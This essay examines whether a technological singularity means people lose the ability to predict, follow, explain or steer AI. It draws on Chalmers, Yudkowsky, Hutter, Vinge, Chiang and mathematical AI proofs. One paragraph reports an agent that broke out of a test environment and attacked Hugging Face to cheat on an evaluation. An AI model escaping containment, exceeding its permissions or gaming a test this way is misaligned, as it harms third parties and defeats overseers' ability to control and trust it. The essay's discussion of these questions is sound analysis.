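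Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned Good's reasoning into a formal argument. He uses AI for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, AI+ for one more intelligent than any person, and AI++ for one as far above the cleverest person as that person is above a mouse. He argues that there will be AI, that AI will soon lead to AI+, and that AI+ will soon lead to AI++, unless something such as a war or a deliberate ban prevents it. Chalmers measures intelligence entirely by behaviour, so the argument doesn't depend on whether the machines understand anything. It also doesn't depend on whether people understand the machines. In a later reply to critics, Chalmers defines a singularity as a rapid rise to superintelligence in which each generation of systems creates a more intelligent one. That definition could be met even if an engineer could explain every step.

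Chalmers separates this from a "speed explosion". Suppose AI researchers need two years of their own time to double the speed at which they run. The first doubling takes two calendar years, the next takes one, and the one after that takes six months:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4

In theory, infinitely many generations fit into four years, and the tenth takes about 34 hours. Physical limits would stop the process long before that, though Chalmers thinks those limits are probably far above human ability. The timetable could be worked out in advance by anyone, even though no one could keep up with the later generations.

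### Three schools

Yudkowsky (2007) sorted accounts of the singularity into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a strong claim. The core claims support one another, but the strong claims conflict.

| School | Main advocate | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Kurzweil | Progress follows smooth curves, so people can predict fairly precisely when new technologies will arrive |
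| Event horizon | Vinge | Nobody can predict what a mind smarter than their own will do, so the future after its creation is absolutely unpredictable |
| Intelligence explosion | Good | Each improvement in intelligence triggers more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction |

Extending today's trend in computing power to 2099 contradicts both of the other schools. The event-horizon school holds that smarter minds would make the trend impossible to forecast, and the intelligence-explosion school holds that they would speed it up. Only the event-horizon school makes a limit on human prediction or understanding part of the singularity.

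Yudkowsky illustrates that limit with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. To know where Deep Blue will move, a person would have to play as well as it does. But a beginner who can't guess a single move can still safely predict that Deep Blue will beat another beginner, because the computer's goal is known and it is good at reaching it. The limit therefore doesn't make the future absolutely unpredictable. The same reasoning would fail for a superhuman machine whose goals nobody knew.

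Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, concludes that every careful account of the singularity combines acceleration, superintelligence and discontinuity. Von Neumann's account fits this poorly, since Vinge thought he had only ordinary progress in mind. Eden explains the discontinuity by comparing it to the event horizon of a black hole, a boundary that nobody outside can see past and that nothing can cross back over. The metaphor therefore contains two separate ideas, that people can't see what is coming and that they can't turn back. The physicist Eric Chaisson, whom Eden considers a powerful critic, accepts acceleration and superintelligence but sees no discontinuity. He argues that, on a cosmic scale, there is no reason to think superintelligence would matter more than earlier increases in complexity.

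### Predicting, following, explaining and steering

Eden writes that people could not "understand or foresee" what comes after a singularity, as if these were the same thing. Accounts of the singularity often merge four claims: that people can't predict events, can't follow them as they happen, can't explain them afterwards, and can't steer them. Ordinary examples show that each can be true while the other three are false.

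| What people can't do | Example | What they can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Predict | The score of a football match | Watch each goal, explain how it happened and stop the game |
| Follow | Millions of particle collisions a second in an accelerator | Predict how often each kind occurs, reconstruct the recorded ones and switch off the beam |
| Explain | The effect of lithium on mood | Predict the average benefit, watch the patient's progress and change the dose |
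| Steer | A solar eclipse | Predict it to the second, watch it and explain it |

Vinge makes all four claims at various points. Kurzweil mainly makes the second, and applies it only to people who don't merge with machines. Good worries only about steering, and Chalmers's argument doesn't depend on any of the four claims.

People might even steer machines far beyond their understanding. Vinge imagines a willing servant a thousand times as capable as its owner, which grants every safe wish. People would live in a universe they "never really understood" but that was "filled with benevolent gods". He doubts that anyone could sustain this arrangement, because rules strict enough to make the servant safe would also make it less capable, and competitors would build machines without the rules. The danger in this argument comes from competition, so better understanding would not necessarily remove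 it.

*The Wandering Must Continue* (2026) gives a reason steering may still depend on understanding. When something fails, understanding is "the difference between a diagnosis and a mystery". Someone who can only switch a machine off can stop a failure but can't repair the fault. *Automation Without Understanding* (2026) asks whether the United States will keep the ability to understand, verify, direct and, if necessary, refuse what machines produce. A government that had lost the first three abilities could still refuse results, but it would have little idea which ones to refuse.

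*Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that in July 2026 an agent running on two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. OpenAI's researchers had not anticipated this, but they could still shut the models down. Elon Musk responded to a post that mentioned the attack by writing, "We are in the Singularity". Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, disagreed because the models were still trying to complete a task that people had set. In his view, a singularity requires AI that escapes control, sets its own goals and can sustain itself. An AI system could meet all three conditions even if people understood exactly how it worked.

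### Observers inside and outside

Hutter (2012) asks in *Can Intelligence Explode?* who would notice a singularity. He imagines a society of software minds that run faster and faster. The minds are insiders, and the ordinary people watching them are outsiders.

If everything in the software world speeds up equally, the insiders may notice nothing unusual, because their clocks and their thoughts speed up together. Outsiders see the acceleration but soon can't follow events. For a while they can study recordings in slow motion, but they fall further and further behind. If the insiders live 1,000 times as fast as people do, a recording of one day contains 1,000 days of events, and watching it slowed to human speed takes almost three years. During that time, the insiders live through another 2,700 years.

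Eventually the recording equipment can't keep up either, and the outsiders can measure only rough physical properties. Hutter doubts they would still connect what they saw with intelligence. He asks whether an intelligence explosion has really happened if neither group experiences one.

A lag doesn't by itself make events impossible to understand. Historians can explain the fall of Rome without studying every day of it, and Hutter's outsiders might learn more from a good summary than from a complete recording. Hutter also argues that an advanced society would compress its information, and that perfectly compressed information looks like random noise. This argument works only for outsiders who have no program to unpack the information and get no help from the insiders, since a compressed photograph also looks like noise until a program unpacks it.

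Hutter allows that insiders could slow down and explain things at a rate people can absorb. He thinks this would work only briefly, because a human brain has limited capacity while the insiders' world keeps growing. Connecting the brain to a computer would not help for long either, since the artificial part would come to do nearly all the thinking. If the software society needed more and more matter for its computers, people would have to compete with it for resources, however well they understood it.

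Vinge distinguishes between weak and strong superhumanity. A weakly superhuman mind is like a human mind that runs faster, so people could in principle understand a slowed-down record of its work. A strongly superhuman mind thinks in ways that people can't. Vinge compares the difference to that between a person and a dog, and doubts that a dog's mind would reach any human insight even if it ran for a thousand years.

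### Ted Chiang's interpreters

Chiang (2000), a one-page story in *Nature*, describes life as one of Hutter's outsiders. The narrator edits a scientific journal that has received no original research for 25 years. "Metahumans", whose parents chose a gene therapy for them before birth, make all the discoveries and share them by a direct neural link that ordinary brains can't use. Human scientists now interpret metahuman work instead.

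Some human scientists decipher rough translations of metahuman papers, and recent experiments have confirmed one reading of ten-year-old publications on genetics. Others take metahuman devices apart to learn the physics behind them, and often gain new insights. A third group studies a giant collider under the Gobi Desert from a distance, using a portable neutrino detector that is also a metahuman device and that nobody can explain.

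People in Chiang's story can't predict or follow the metahumans' research, but even they can explain some of it about a decade late. They also keep some control over their own future, since hardly any parents now choose the gene therapy that would make their children metahumans. The story is fiction, though, and Chiang makes interpretation easier by having the metahumans' work translated into human language.

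Critics in the story call the interpreters' work a waste of time, comparing it to Native Americans studying how to smelt bronze when they could already get steel tools from Europe. The editor replies that people are not competing with metahumans, and that human researchers may notice uses that metahumans miss because metahumans don't share human concerns. For example, a metahuman might never think of a therapy that would let people gradually raise their own intelligence. This gives people a practical reason to understand research even if they can no longer do it as well as machines.

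4gravitons' *Science as Hermeneutics* (2020) calls the world of Chiang's interpreters "oddly familiar". By 2026, volunteers were mapping the uncommented code of the Riemann proof, and physicists had stripped down machine-designed detectors to see which parts mattered. These volunteers and physicists have an advantage over Chiang's interpreters because they can use AI systems to help them read, shorten and explain a result.

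### Gamburd's gap in mathematics

Gamburd argues that mathematics is heading for a singularity of its own. For three centuries, he writes, there was no gap between the mathematics that had been certified and the mathematics that a human mathematician understood, apart from a few contested exceptions. On 8 September 2026, when OpenAI released its Navier–Stokes proof, the gap became 166 pages and 616,000 lines of Lean, and he sees nothing in the machine that would stop it from growing. But he places the turning point at the moment when mathematicians accept a proof that nobody can follow, and in September 2026 he thought they could still refuse. A machine that was superhuman only in mathematics could bring this about, so the threshold doesn't depend on the kind of singularity that futurists describe.

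Gamburd's own notes list cases in which there was a gap between a proof and human understanding of it. In a 1971 paper, the mathematician Peter Swinnerton-Dyer reported results that relied on a computer calculation, and warned that even a patient reader could not verify them by working through the proof. Gamburd reasonably replies that, for the classification of finite simple groups, somebody understood every part. But he calls the 200-terabyte proof from 2016 about colouring whole numbers "a pure certificate".

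Mathematicians had also certified false results, which means they had accepted claims that nobody correctly understood. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* describes a school of Italian geometers who published deep theorems between the 1880s and the 1930s on foundations that later mathematicians judged unsound, and some of their claims were false. Vladimir Voevodsky found that the main claim of his well-known 1991 paper was false. He thought such errors survived because nobody checks a trusted author's technical arguments in detail.

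Lines of code are a poor measure of the gap in human understanding. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had written a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in more than 13 million lines, over twenty times the length of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes code, but mathematicians have understood a proof of Fermat's theorem since the 1990s. The Riemann proof became far shorter within five days, but nobody came to understand it in that time. A better measure would be the share of important theorems that at least one person can explain, or how long each takes to explain, but nobody has collected those figures.

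Still, the proof that came out that September solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics with a strategy a machine had assembled, and nobody was known to have read all of it at the time. Gamburd himself writes that understanding remained available but became "optional", because a theorem could now be certain without it. Mathematicians can still decide to explain these proofs, so the date marks a change in what it takes to be sure of a theorem and is little evidence of any change in what people can understand.

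### Altman's event horizon

Altman (2025), the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity*, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." In Vinge's sense, nobody past that horizon could tell what was coming. But Altman went on to make dated predictions, including that 2026 would probably bring systems capable of novel insights. The disproof of the unit distance conjecture in May 2026 fits that prediction well, so at least one person past the supposed horizon could predict developments about a year ahead.

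Fortune (2025) read the remark as describing the point at which AI begins to improve itself. Altman's wording was more cautious. He called using AI to speed up AI research "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" and said it was not the same as a system rewriting its own code without help.

Klainerman, a mathematician at Princeton, argues that AI has not crossed this threshold either. AlphaZero taught itself chess, but within a framework people designed. The Darwin Gödel Machine repeatedly changes its own coding software and tests the changes, and AlphaEvolve improves algorithms, including some used to train its underlying language model. In his view, none of them comes close to showing self-sustaining acceleration. He compares them to the parts of a living cell, because biologists can make many of those parts but cannot assemble a working cell.

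The comparison doesn't show that AI will face the same obstacle. Direct tests of AI research are better evidence, and their results are mixed. On some tasks, AI models now choose experiments more efficiently than recruited experts, but other models failed to invent a training method as good as a recent human one. Neither result is much evidence about human understanding, because AI could improve itself by methods that people can understand, or stop improving and still produce proofs that nobody can follow.

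Altman might also have meant that there is no way back, but he gives no evidence for that. Hutter thought in 2012 that a singularity might already be unavoidable, because governments find it hard to resist technology and market forces. He pointed to climate change, where progress has been slow, though not for lack of explanations.

Altman's description of progress as "one smooth curve" fits poorly with any event horizon. He says the curve always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. An exponential curve looks like that from every point, so no point on it stands out as a threshold. If a quantity doubles every year, the next year always adds as much as all the previous years together. In the speed explosion, by contrast, each doubling takes less time than the one before, so the process has a definite end date. On Altman's curve, a threshold would have to come from something outside the curve,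 such as a limit on how fast people can learn.

Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that by July 2026 Altman was saying, "We are now, like, in the singularity." He had expected the change to feel "impressive but manageable" to those living through it. This matches the physics of black holes, since a traveller who falls into a very large one would notice nothing special on crossing the horizon. So people can't tell from how life feels whether they have crossed it.

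### Whether there is a threshold

Understanding comes in degrees, so it could decline without reaching an obvious threshold. Suppose a field has 10,000 verified results and people understand 9,000 of them. Each year machines add 1,000 results, and people come to understand another 200. After ten years the field has 20,000 results, of which people understand 11,000, so the share has fallen from 90% to 55%. It keeps falling towards 20%, but no single year stands out. People also understand more results every year, so a falling share is not necessarily a loss of understanding. The decline in share would matter much more if people had to base decisions on results they did not understand.

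The changes would also come at different times in different fields. Gamburd quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who thinks current systems can invent new solutions only where problems consist of symbols, reasoning means manipulating those symbols, and a computer can check the answer. On LeCun's account, only mathematics, coding and anything that ordinary software can simulate accurately meet these conditions. Mathematicians could therefore fall behind AI systems years before, say, historians do.

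Most people have never understood the frontier of any science, so they might not notice if experts stopped understanding it too. But they can benefit from an expert's understanding without sharing it, as patients do when a doctor knows which drugs are dangerous together. They would lose that benefit if no expert understood the drugs either.

Mathematicians have also regained understanding many times. *Truth, Beauty, and the Machine* points out that they have long dealt with truths that were found before anyone understood them. According to *Automation Without Understanding*, nine mathematicians explained the disproof of the unit distance conjecture on the day OpenAI announced it. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture, a problem about three-dimensional spaces, in 2002 and 2003, and other mathematicians spent years writing long accounts that filled in the details.

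Even a proof written by a person can leave most experts unable to agree for years on whether it works. In 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki posted papers claiming to prove the abc conjecture, a central problem about whole numbers. Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix reported a gap in 2018, and Mochizuki rejected their criticism. His own institute's journal published the papers in 2021, but *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* notes that mathematicians in general have still not accepted them.

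There could still be a real threshold, possibly in teaching. If every 100 experts in a subject train 110 successors, their understanding can last indefinitely. If they train only 80, the number of experts falls to 33 after five generations and 11 after ten, even though no individual has forgotten anything. The threshold is one successor per expert, and it is sharp even though each person's understanding comes in degrees. A field that falls below it can recover as long as a few experts or good textbooks remain. Mathematicians have spent more than thirty years rewriting the classification of finite simple groups so that, as Gamburd puts it, one mind might hold it. AI teachers could help a field train more successors, but students may not want to learn work that machines already do better.

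The other possibility is that no human could understand some explanations. In 2022 the mathematician Akshay Venkatesh imagined machines changing mathematical language so much that mathematicians of today and of the near future could hardly understand one another, "at least without a great effort". Students already make a great effort to learn modern mathematics, so even such a change would not make the new ideas unlearnable. To show that an explanation was beyond people, someone would have to find that able students kept failing to learn it despite years of good teaching. Even then, someone might later find a simpler explanation. In the 1820s Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula built from ordinary arithmetic and roots can solve equations of the fifth degree. Évariste Galois then used the symmetries of the solutions to explain why. Klainerman notes that Galois's ideas transformed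 algebra and that mathematicians have essentially forgotten Abel's original proof.
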